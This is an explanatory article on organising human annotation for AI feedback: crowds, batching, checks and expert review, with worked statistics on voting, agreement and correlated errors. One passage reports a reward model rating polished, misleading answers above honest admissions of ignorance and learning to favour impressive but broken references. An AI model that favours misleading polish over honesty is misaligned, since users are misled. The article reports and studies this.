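# Matching annotation tasks to crowds, batches, checks and expert review when collecting human feedback for AI

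## Annotation tasks and the four ways of collecting judgements

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is the work annotators do to show developers which of a model's outputs are good, which are bad and what a better one would look like. Some annotators are crowdworkers, whom developers recruit in large numbers through online platforms and who have no specialist knowledge of the subject. Others are experts with training or professional experience in it. An item is whatever an annotator judges, such as a pair of chatbot answers, a summary of a news story or the record of everything a software agent did on a computer. Items vary widely in how much work they take and how easy they are to misjudge, so a way of organising annotators that suits one kind can waste money or produce bad data on another.

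Developers use the feedback in three ways. First, annotators write demonstrations, which show the kind of answers the model should give, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Second, annotators judge finished outputs so that the developer can tell whether a new version is better than the old one. Third, developers use human judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an output. They use its scores during training because no company can pay people to score every output the model produces.

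The usual raw material for a reward model is the preference comparison: an annotator sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better. The developer then fits the scores to the choices, most often with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the outputs scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Consistent mistakes by annotators therefore pass into the reward model, and then into the behaviour of the model it trains. A single choice also carries little information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that it records the direction of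 a preference but not its strength.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divides annotation tasks into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling includes tasks such as naming the species of a plant in a photograph. Evaluation includes scoring an essay against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and preference comparison, in which the annotator picks the better of two answers. Production means making something new, such as a caption or a demonstration.

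One project can call for more than one kind of task. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people with formal education and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote hard questions from their own practice and then judged model-written answers to them. For each sentence of an answer, they rated its relevance, its correctness, whether the cited evidence supported it, whether the source was reliable, and whether the sentence needed a citation. Answers averaged 5.79 sentences, so with one more rating for overall usefulness, each answer required about thirty ratings. The experts also had to rewrite whatever was wrong.

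### Duration and difficulty

An annotation item can be "hard" because of its duration or its difficulty, which are different things. Duration is the working time a competent annotator needs for one item, including reading. Difficulty is how likely a given kind of annotator is to get the item wrong even with enough time.

All four combinations occur. Deciding which of two short replies is in French takes seconds, and almost nobody gets it wrong. One question in the collection of Malaviya and colleagues asks why gallic acid has an affinity with trivalent iron ions. A one-sentence answer takes no longer to read than the French reply, yet a crowdworker can do little more than guess whether it is right. (A chemist would find it easy, which is why the definition has to mention the kind of annotator.)

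Some items are long but need no special knowledge. In one case from *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge recordings of computer work, someone completes a project-management job and then posts to a channel that the whole organisation reads, which the instruction did not request. Anybody who reaches that step can recognise the problem, but finding it means going through the recording. Another of the experts' questions, which asks for an experiment to observe physics missing from the Standard Model, gives an item that is both long and hard. A physicist has to work through the answer claim by claim and source by source, and may still be unsure at the end. Across all fields, the experts marked only just over half of the claims as definitely correct.

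Published timings show that annotation tasks vary in length. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they chose between two chatbot answers or marked them as equal. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained each decision aloud. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates read 60 pairs of 400- to 600-word stories and answered six questions about each pair. Lù and colleagues gave their annotators the longest task, which was to invent pairs of closely related instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so that each recording was matched with an instruction it did not fulfil, and reviewers confirmed the mismatch.

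| Work on one item | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two chatbot answers | mean 56–57 seconds, median 47–48 | He and colleagues |
| Explaining that choice aloud (additional) | mean 275–309 seconds, median 210–281 | He and colleagues |
| Comparing two short stories on six questions | median 5.2 minutes | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |
| Confirming and classifying a mismatch between instruction and recording | average 15 minutes | Lù and colleagues |
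| Reviewing a recording (two stages) | average 1.7 hours, then 1.2 hours | Lù and colleagues |
| Devising and recording a computer task | average 4 hours | Lù and colleagues |

At these rates, a thousand hours of work produces about 63,000 bare choices between chatbot answers or 250 recorded computer tasks. If those hours must also cover all the reviewing, the number of recorded tasks falls to 140.

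The figures are not strictly comparable, because He and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the time for a choice, while the hours for the computer tasks come from the vendor that supplied the annotators. Nearly all of the four hours went into work other than the recorded performance, such as devising the instructions, since the 850 recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. The project took 6,077.5 hours rather than the 1,960 first estimated, because calibrating the reviewers led to extra rounds of review.

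Response time is easy to log and gives some indication of how difficult a comparison is, because people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues built a training method on this idea, but they treat response time as a noisy signal because it also depends on how fast the individual works and how complex the task is. Their method therefore never compares one person's times with another's. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group that should be alike, such as those from one annotator, and uses only that order as a sign of preference strength. On synthetic data, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using only 61 to 83% as many comparisons. The response times in that test were also simulated, so it doesn't show how much signal real ones carry.

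Annotators can work at very different speeds. Among the seven story readers, median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was an English major and professional reader. Excluding that reader changed the overall result by 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as excluding several of the slower readers.

Length is also a poor proxy for difficulty. Lù and colleagues had three AI models judge each recording eight times, and classed a recording as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. Hard recordings had a median of 122 steps, compared with 118 for easy ones. This measures difficulty for models, and people may find different items hard, but it gives little support for sending long items to experts and short ones to the crowd. People can also disagree about short items. The annotators who needed under a minute per choice still differed from the majority label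 on 20 to 23% of items.

### Agreement and its limits

Where no answer key exists, disagreement between annotators is the usual evidence that something is wrong. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead badly when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe, each marks 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and their labels match on 84. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone yields 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

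κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The low value is fair here because the annotators agree on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. If both had split their labels evenly between safe and unsafe, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

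Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement rather than agreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It calculates the chance level from everyone's pooled labels, so it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and numerical scales. In the example, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa.

Any two of the seven story readers agreed 53.8% of the time on a choice between two options, where chance would give about 50%, and alpha was 0.070. Earlier annotators had used the same rubric on stories with larger gaps in quality and reached about 0.72. The same rubric can therefore produce high agreement or almost none beyond chance, depending on how close the items are in quality. One reader preferred the story from the newer "reasoning" model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%, which looks more like a difference in taste than guessing, though the study cannot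 rule out fatigue or a rubric too coarse for close pairs.

Annotators who follow the same misleading instruction will agree with one another and all be wrong. Harvey and colleagues use measurement theory to explain that agreement bears on reliability (whether repeating the measurement would give the same result) but not on validity (whether it measures the right thing). Four of their ten interviewees acknowledged the problem. People in the field still aim for high agreement, partly because reviewers of their papers expect it, even though there are at least 22 published measures of agreement and no settled threshold for a good score.

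The right response to a bad label depends on its source. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources, including error, ambiguity, impossible items and subjectivity. Suppose an annotator is comparing two medical answers for helpfulness. If she is tired and picks the longer one without reading it, she has made an error, and the manager can give her feedback, retrain her or drop her labels. If the instructions do not say whether a refusal to name a dose counts as helpful, the task is ambiguous and the instructions need rewriting. If the file cuts off the patient's question, the item is impossible to judge, and someone must repair or discard it. If two careful annotators disagree over whether bluntness is a virtue, the difference is subjective. Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions or a finer set of labels, though instructions may do little to settle a matter of taste.

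The last source is the annotator's identity. A label can look fine but be useless because the wrong party supplied it. For example, a project may want human preferences, but a crowdworker pastes the answers into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's choice.

Telling these causes of disagreement apart takes some effort. A manager can give the same person the same item again later. Someone who repeats a minority verdict probably holds a different view, while someone who changes it probably slipped the first time. A button for "this item cannot be judged" helps separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. Hardly anyone runs the repeat test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported one. They also describe managers who took low agreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although widespread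 disagreement more likely comes from the instructions or the data.

All ten interviewees had struggled to choose annotators, by far the biggest decision they reported in managing them. They had to decide whether the work required expertise and whether it required a human at all. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly. Two had found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people, but that these errors were harder to explain. The interviewees are a small sample of researchers, all in North America and half of them working on legal text, and commercial data suppliers might describe the problem differently.

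### Four strategies and what each one needs

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) gives an older rule of thumb, based on a workshop of more than 30 annotation managers at Bloomberg. It recommends crowds for simple work that needs little training, outside vendors for private data and somewhat harder tasks, and employees for complex work or legally restricted information. It advises breaking complex projects into the smallest pieces that still need a human, but warns that some annotation needs an expert who can look at all or large parts of the data at once.

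That is sensible, but "simple" and "complex" again conflate duration with difficulty. A working hypothesis that separates them is that the right strategy depends on three properties of the items: whether annotators' mistakes are independent, whether items share preparation, and whether the result can be tested with little effort. The hypothesis would be wrong if, for example, ordinary annotators made the same mistakes on most difficult items however carefully a manager chose the annotators, or if such tests worked only on easy items.

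Spreading means collecting several independent judgements of the same item and combining them, for instance by majority vote. It works when annotators do better than chance and their errors are mostly independent, so that correct judgements can outvote one person's mistake. Errors from fatigue are probably independent enough, but ambiguous instructions can lead many annotators to make the same mistake. On the gallic acid question, annotators may do worse than chance if the wrong explanation sounds better than the right one, in which case adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

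Batching means giving one annotator a group of items to do together. It helps when the annotator has to read or learn something only once for the whole group, such as a long contract that twenty questions refer to. Otherwise, it has little benefit. He et al. handed out their comparisons in batches of ten, but every item was a separate conversation, so the batches gave annotators convenient places to stop but didn't reduce their reading.

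Checking means having one annotator do the work and then testing the result. The test may be a program that runs the submitted code, an audit of a sample, or gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the rest. Checking is worthwhile only if the test takes less effort than doing the work again. Lù and colleagues give a favourable case, in which a reviewer needed 15 minutes to confirm that a recording failed the swapped instruction, while making the recording took four hours. Confirming success took longer, and with the two longer reviews included, the project spent 3.15 hours on checking for every four on production. The researchers still had to drop 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of success because they could not resolve the reviewers' doubts.

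Expert review is for items that don't suit the other three methods. Ordinary annotators can only guess at these items or all make the same mistake, preparing for one item doesn't help with others, and there is no easy test for the answer. One or a few qualified people take as long as each item needs. Developers can reduce the number of items left for experts by routing, which means deciding beforehand whether a model, a crowdworker or an expert should judge each item. Even an expert can't judge an item with missing information, and a specialist may be the wrong person to ask when the aim is to learn what ordinary users prefer.

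## The case for spreading judgements over many people

A developer who spreads judgements pays for more annotators instead of better ones. In *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics*, Good and Su (2013) consider jobs that take a few seconds each and that anyone who can follow short instructions can do. They claim that combining several people's answers to each item typically produces labels as good as those of experts, or better. In one study they describe, 150 crowdworkers judged whether marks on colon scans were polyps. At one cent a judgement, 20 judgements on each of 268 marks cost $53.60 and took three and a half days, and the votes were about as accurate as a machine-learning system.

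People who favour spreading judgements over many people expect careless errors to cancel out. The same money can buy quick judgements on a thousand prompts from hundreds of people, or slow, careful ones on fifty prompts from a few people. If the labels will train a model, there is also a case for covering the thousand, because the model will later receive requests that resemble none of the fifty.

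### How majority voting removes errors

Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, and one annotator's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. Three annotators produce a correct majority if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.7 the total is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number n of annotators, the same reasoning gives

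P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. With five annotators at p = 0.7, the terms for five, four and three correct votes are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837.

| Votes per item | Each annotator right 70% of the time | Each annotator right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
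| 1 | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 40.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 39.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 37.9% |

Majority voting amplifies annotators' tendency to be right or wrong. If they are right more often than not, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right, though each extra pair of votes helps less than the one before. If they are wrong more often than not, as crowdworkers may be on the gallic acid question, each extra pair makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and the growing agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

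### Weighting annotators without an answer key

A plain vote also ignores differences in skill. Good and Su cite a project in which crowdworkers checked 1,733 suggested links between genes and mutations. The majority vote was right on 83.8% of them, while the best worker, who checked more than 1,000, scored 90.5%.

An organiser who knows each annotator's accuracy can weight their votes. For items with two possible labels, Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, weight each vote by log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one annotator at 90% narrowly outvotes five at 60%. Someone who guesses at random gets zero. Anyone who does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other label.

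The organiser usually doesn't know which annotators are accurate. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' error rates and the correct labels together, using only the labels the annotators gave. Suppose three annotators label 100 answers as safe or unsafe, and half of the answers are safe. Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time, on both kinds of answer, and their errors are independent. On average, all three agree on 45 answers, Ana disagrees with the other two on 13, and Ben and Cleo are each alone on 21. A majority vote gets about 87 answers right on average, fewer than the 90 Ana would get by herself.

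1. Estimate the labels. The majority vote is a reasonable start.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rate against those labels. Ana differs from the majority on 13% of answers, and Ben and Cleo on 21% each.
3. Estimate the labels again, using the error rates as weights. Where Ana stands alone, the odds that she is right are (0.87/0.13) / (0.79/0.21)² ≈ 0.47, a probability of 32%. The method keeps this probability and does not round it down to a verdict for Ben and Cleo.
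4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the second round, Ana gets 32% credit for each answer where she disagrees with all the others. The estimated error rates become 15% for her and 26% for the others, and the probability that she is right on those answers rises to 41%. It passes 50% in the seventh round and levels off at 62%, by which time the estimated error rates have reached the true 10% and 30%. The final labels follow Ana on all 13 disputed answers, and about 90 of the 100 are right. If the method had rounded the probabilities to definite answers in the first round, it would have sided with the majority in every later round.

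Ana stands out because she agrees with Ben on 66 answers and with Cleo on 66, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 58.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, because an annotator who calls everything safe gets every unsafe answer wrong but no safe ones. With ten possible labels, each annotator needs a ten-by-ten table, and twenty labelled items are too few to estimate it. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, describe simpler versions with one reliability score per person. They also note that the 1979 method has been among the best performers in several benchmark comparisons.

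Dawid and Skene's method still assumes independent errors. If Ben and Cleo are misled by the same phrase, they will agree more often, and the method will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate Ana's, even though she is right. A small set of items with known answers guards against this. When Snow and colleagues estimated error rates from expert labels, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0% on one task and 3.4% on another, compared with plain voting.

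### When the answer is not a category

Voting requires at least two people to give the same answer. That is no problem for a preference comparison, but two people who translate a paragraph or write a demonstration will almost never produce the same text. Braylan and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two answers are instead of checking whether they match. The organiser supplies a distance measure suited to the task, and one usually exists already, because any score for comparing a model's output with a correct answer will do.

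Suppose three people highlight the passage in a document that contains an error. One marks words 4 to 9, another words 5 to 9 and the third words 5 to 12. An exact-match vote is a three-way tie. An alternative is to measure the distance between two answers by counting the words that only one of them includes. The first and second answers are then 1 word apart, the second and third 3 apart, and the first and third 4 apart. The second answer is chosen because it has the smallest average distance from the others (2 words). More elaborate versions of this method use the distances to estimate each annotator's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene used matches.

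An organiser can also merge some answers into one that nobody gave, for example by averaging numbers or the corners of boxes that people draw around an object in a picture. Free text can't be averaged, so the organiser has to pick one of the existing answers or pay someone to combine them. Braylan and colleagues advise against aggregation where many different answers are equally good, because it discards all but one. If ten people each write a condolence letter to demonstrate a good one, keeping all ten is probably more useful than reducing them to one.

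### Evidence that crowds can match experts

In the classic test, Snow and colleagues took five language tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten answers per item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels.

| Task | Ten crowdworkers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating six emotions in 100 headlines | average correlation with experts 0.669 | one expert with the other experts: 0.576 |
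| Rating the similarity of 30 word pairs | correlation with published scores 0.952 | ten people in an earlier study: 0.958 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | experts agreed with each other on 91% and 96% in two samples |
| Deciding which of two events came first | 94% correct | no expert figure for this version |
| Choosing the meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | best automatic system: 98% |

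For the headlines, Snow and colleagues also worked out how many crowdworkers it took to match one expert. It took two for anger, disgust and sadness, five for whether the headline was positive or negative overall, seven for joy and nine for surprise. Ten were not enough for fear, where their averaged ratings scored 0.689 against the expert's 0.711. The average across all seven ratings was four. On the "president" task, the crowd's only apparent error was a mistake in the experts' answer key, which labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label.

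The comparison favours the crowd a little, because it sets an average of several people against one expert, and averaging several experts would improve their results too. Snow and colleagues also chose tasks they expected non-experts to find natural. The results show that voting removes a good deal of noise from work most people can do, but they are weaker evidence about more specialised work.

Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, gave workers the harder task of highlighting every mention of a disease in 593 abstracts of medical papers, which experts had already annotated. A highlight counted as correct only if it covered exactly the same words as the experts' highlight. Fifteen workers read each abstract at six cents apiece, and the researchers kept a highlight if enough workers had made it. They measured precision (the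 share of kept highlights that matched the experts'), recall (the share of the experts' highlights that the crowd kept) and F, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Workers who had to agree, out of 15 | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.980 | 0.603 |
| 6 | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| 15 | 0.984 | 0.269 | 0.423 |

Accepting any highlight made by at least one of the fifteen workers catches nearly every disease mention but also lets in many wrong highlights. When all fifteen must agree, almost every accepted highlight is right, but nearly three-quarters of the mentions are missed. The organiser can set the threshold according to which error matters more. The best balance came at six votes, below a majority of eight, probably because a worker who overlooks a mention in effect votes against it.

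With one worker per abstract, the F score was 0.78, and it levelled off at about 0.87 with eight or more. The researchers chose the threshold of six by comparing results with the experts' labels, which somebody annotating new material wouldn't have. The workers were also screened and trained. Of the 346 people who took the entrance test, 145 passed and went on to annotate, and each practised on four abstracts with feedback. Software trained on the crowd's labels had an F score of 0.739 on new abstracts, compared with 0.785 for the same software trained on the experts' labels. The crowd's labels cost $573.60 in total, and whether that gap matters depends on how much more text could be annotated with the money saved.

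Collecting several labels per item may be unnecessary if the labels will be used to train a model. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the emotion in headlines, using either one expert's ratings or one crowd rating per headline. The crowd-trained version did better on average for five of the seven ratings. They suggest this is because each expert has a personal slant that runs through the whole dataset, whereas a set of crowd ratings mixes the slants of many people. Both programs predicted poorly, with average correlations of 0.137 and 0.122 with the experts' ratings, so the result is only suggestive.

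### Anthropic's bet on breadth in 2022

The AI company Anthropic took a similar approach on a much larger scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The company collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

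Bai and colleagues gave two reasons for relying on crowdworkers' intuitions. They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful for the effort as a smaller dataset with more validation and filtering. They therefore let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not screen them by label quality. Instead, they spot-checked the workers' writing, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges.

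Only the person holding the conversation made each choice, so errors could cancel only in the reward model, which fits one set of scores to everybody's choices. There is some evidence that they did. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. Yet the largest reward model, trained on those workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. It also scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another group had reported an average human score of 75%.

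On that test, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time scoring a thorough, polished answer containing misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspected that these human-written answers were too unlike the training data. But they also reported that crowdworkers, whom they had not expected to do much fact-checking, often preferred replies with web links that did not work. When many people share a weakness for impressive-looking references, collecting more of their choices will only train the reward model to favour such references more reliably.

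When Anthropic reviewed its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, so the dataset had more breadth in its conversations than in the people who produced them. Work was also concentrated, though less so, in Good, Nanis and Su's study, where 23 of the 145 workers annotated more than 100 abstracts each. To collect many independent viewpoints, a project has to cap how much any one person can do, or it will mostly get the views of the fastest workers.

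### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Everything above depends on annotators making different mistakes. The correlation between their errors, r, measures how much they overlap. It is 0 if knowing that one person is wrong on an item doesn't help you predict whether another is, and 1 if everyone is wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose each vote has variance s². If n votes are independent, their average has variance s²/n, so more votes mean less noise. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to the variance of m independent votes, s²/m, and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

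m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.4, five votes are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent votes, and fifteen are equivalent to about 2.3. However many votes the organiser buys, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent votes, which here is 2.5.

A project can estimate r from a few dozen items with known answers. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them should both be wrong on 9% of items. If they are both wrong on 17.4% instead, then r = (0.174 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4.

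Correlation can arise even when nobody copies and the instructions are clear, because some items mislead most people. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70%, as in the earlier table, but five votes now get only 78.6% of labels right instead of 83.7%. The correlation is 0.19, which makes five votes equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and three independent votes would give a similar accuracy of 78.4%. The formula is less reliable for large crowds. Here it gives a limit of 5.25 independent votes, which suggests an accuracy of about 84%, but accuracy actually approaches 80% as the crowd grows, because extra votes make a wrong majority more likely on a fifth of the items.

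Finding the items that fool people and sending those items elsewhere helps with this problem, as does recruiting annotators who are likely to be fooled by different things. Repeating the vote with more people of the same kind does not help.

### Crowdworkers who answer with language models

Chatbots are a newer source of correlation between annotators' judgements. If several annotators paste an item into the same model, the organiser pays several times for one opinion.

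The first widely cited estimate, from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. The researchers inferred this from keystrokes and a program for recognising synthetic text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), examined ways to stop it. Prolific, a rival recruitment platform, says that about 30% of workers in that study used models and that simple measures cut the figure by almost half. It adds that the task was unusually tempting to do with a chatbot. Asking workers not to use models also had a drawback, because their summaries then contained fewer of the essential keywords.

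Later studies found large differences between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model. However, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found a similar rate for that platform, about 9%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring analysis, in which only Mechanical Turk was a concern, with chatbots apparently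 completing 16% of responses.

The suspected answers were also more alike, which matters for voting. Xu and Malkin scored how similar answers were in meaning and got an average of 0.535 among suspected model users, against 0.347 among everyone else. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Some of this may reflect the platform, since 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of participants there also had closely related internet addresses and may not have been separate people. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds. Of these, 44 had seen model-written answers, and 14 of those 44 had noticed strong similarity between answers from different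 workers.

To estimate the damage roughly, suppose a share q of annotators use the same model, which always gives the same verdict on a given item and is right as often as a person. Any two annotators then have identical errors with probability q² and independent ones otherwise, so r = q². At the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, five votes are worth 4.9 independent ones. At the 33–46% estimated in 2023 they are worth between 3.5 and 2.7, and at 83.7% only 1.3. Moderate cheating does limited damage because the model makes two annotators' errors coincide only when both of them use it on the same item.

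These studies all concern written answers, and preference comparisons may be different. Choosing between two replies takes one click, so using a chatbot saves less effort, but there is also no pasted text to detect. On a multiple-choice question that current chatbots answered correctly, the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots scored 67.4%, while the others scored 90.9%. This suggests that many of the suspected participants clicked carelessly without consulting a chatbot. Careless clicks lower accuracy, but they are mostly independent of each other.

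Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. On Prolific, no AI use was detected among 50 people who were asked not to use it, but so few had been using it before that this proves little. Recruiting from a better pool of participants seems to help more than adding these controls.

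Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to the company's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The platform had supplied the workers for Snow and colleagues and for the disease study, and about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, so much of the evidence for cheap crowds comes from a workforce that nobody can hire any more. The remaining platforms look much cleaner, but their workers may paste in a chatbot's verdict. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with trained human coders more often than crowdworkers did. On tasks like those, pasting in a chatbot's verdict may improve the label, but the developer could have bought the same verdict directly from the model for less.

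## The case for giving one person many related items

When five people vote on a question about a long contract, the developer pays for five readings of the contract. If reading takes most of the time, it makes more sense to have one person read the contract and answer every question about it. Similarly, someone who has spent half an hour learning a rubric should use it on more than one item.

If set-up takes s minutes, each item then takes m minutes, and the batch contains b items, the time per item is

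s/b + m.

If an annotator spends ten minutes reading and one minute answering each question, a single question takes 11 minutes. The average time per question falls to 2 minutes with ten questions, 1.5 with twenty and 1.2 with fifty. Most of the saving comes from the first ten questions, and the average never falls below one minute. Batching also saves little when set-up is short. If reading takes ten seconds and deciding takes a minute, a batch of ten only reduces the time per item from 70 seconds to 61.

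Reading a contract helps an annotator only with questions about that contract, so one person should answer all of them. Learning the instructions helps with every item in the task, even if the items have nothing else in common.

### Fifty-two questions about one video

*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea by asking crowdworkers which of 157 household activities, such as running or putting a cup somewhere, occurred in video clips averaging 30 seconds. The researchers grouped most activities by object, which left 52 main questions. Workers saw the detailed questions about books, for example, only after ticking that someone was handling a book. They watched each clip at double speed and ticked whatever occurred. Watching took an average of 14.1 seconds, and each question took another 1.15. By the formula, that is 15.25 seconds per question with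 one question per viewing, and 1.42 seconds with all 52.

The researchers varied the number of questions per viewing on 140 videos. Covering the whole list one question at a time took 8.61 minutes per video, compared with 1.10 minutes when one worker answered everything after a single viewing. (The formula gives 13 minutes for the one-question version, but workers with only one question seemed to hurry through the video.)

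Recall of the activities already known to be in the clips fell from 56.3% with one question to 45.0% with 52. The sharp drop came after five to seven questions, about the number of items people can hold in short-term memory. Precision rose from 81.0% to 86.4%. Sigurdsson and colleagues suggest that workers who repeatedly answer "no" worry that they are doing the task wrong and start ticking boxes they are unsure about.

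Because one worker may miss an activity that another notices, the researchers had several people go through the list and counted an activity as present if anyone ticked it.

| Questions per viewing | Passes through the list | Minutes per video | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.2 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 52 | 3 | 3.8 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 52 | 5 | 6.3 | 85.3% | 81.2% |

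The 52-question version performed best, even though the researchers had improved the other two with techniques from earlier trials. A 26-question version did about as well. If five people each found 45% of the activities independently, together they would find 1 − 0.55⁵ = 95%. In practice, five people found 85%, so there are probably some activities that most viewers miss, though the 45% comes from a separate experiment.

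For clips under 20 seconds, the number of questions per viewing made little difference. For clips of 40 to 60 seconds, 4.4 minutes of work per video gave 62.7% recall with 52 questions per viewing and 37.4% with five. The formula predicts this pattern because longer clips have a larger s.

### Taking turns instead of working in parallel

Ticking a box takes about a second. When annotators write or speak their answers, producing the answer can take longer than studying the material. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, therefore separate the two for people describing images. If n people describe an image independently, the total time is

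n × observing time + the sum of their answering times.

In the sequential method, the first person describes the whole image aloud. The next person reads a transcript and adds only what is missing. Each person still spends the same time looking at the image, and later annotators also have to read, so the method saves time only if their shorter answers make up for the reading.

In a test with eight participants, two people working in sequence recorded 36.72 details per image in 88 seconds, while two working in parallel recorded 33.61 in 118 seconds. (A detail is a link between an object and a property, such as a car and its colour.) The overlap between the two people's descriptions fell from 69% to 30%. Shen and colleagues put the time saving at about 48%, but their timings give 25%. An image-search model scored only slightly higher after training on the sequential descriptions (41.13%) than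 after training on the parallel ones (40.52%).

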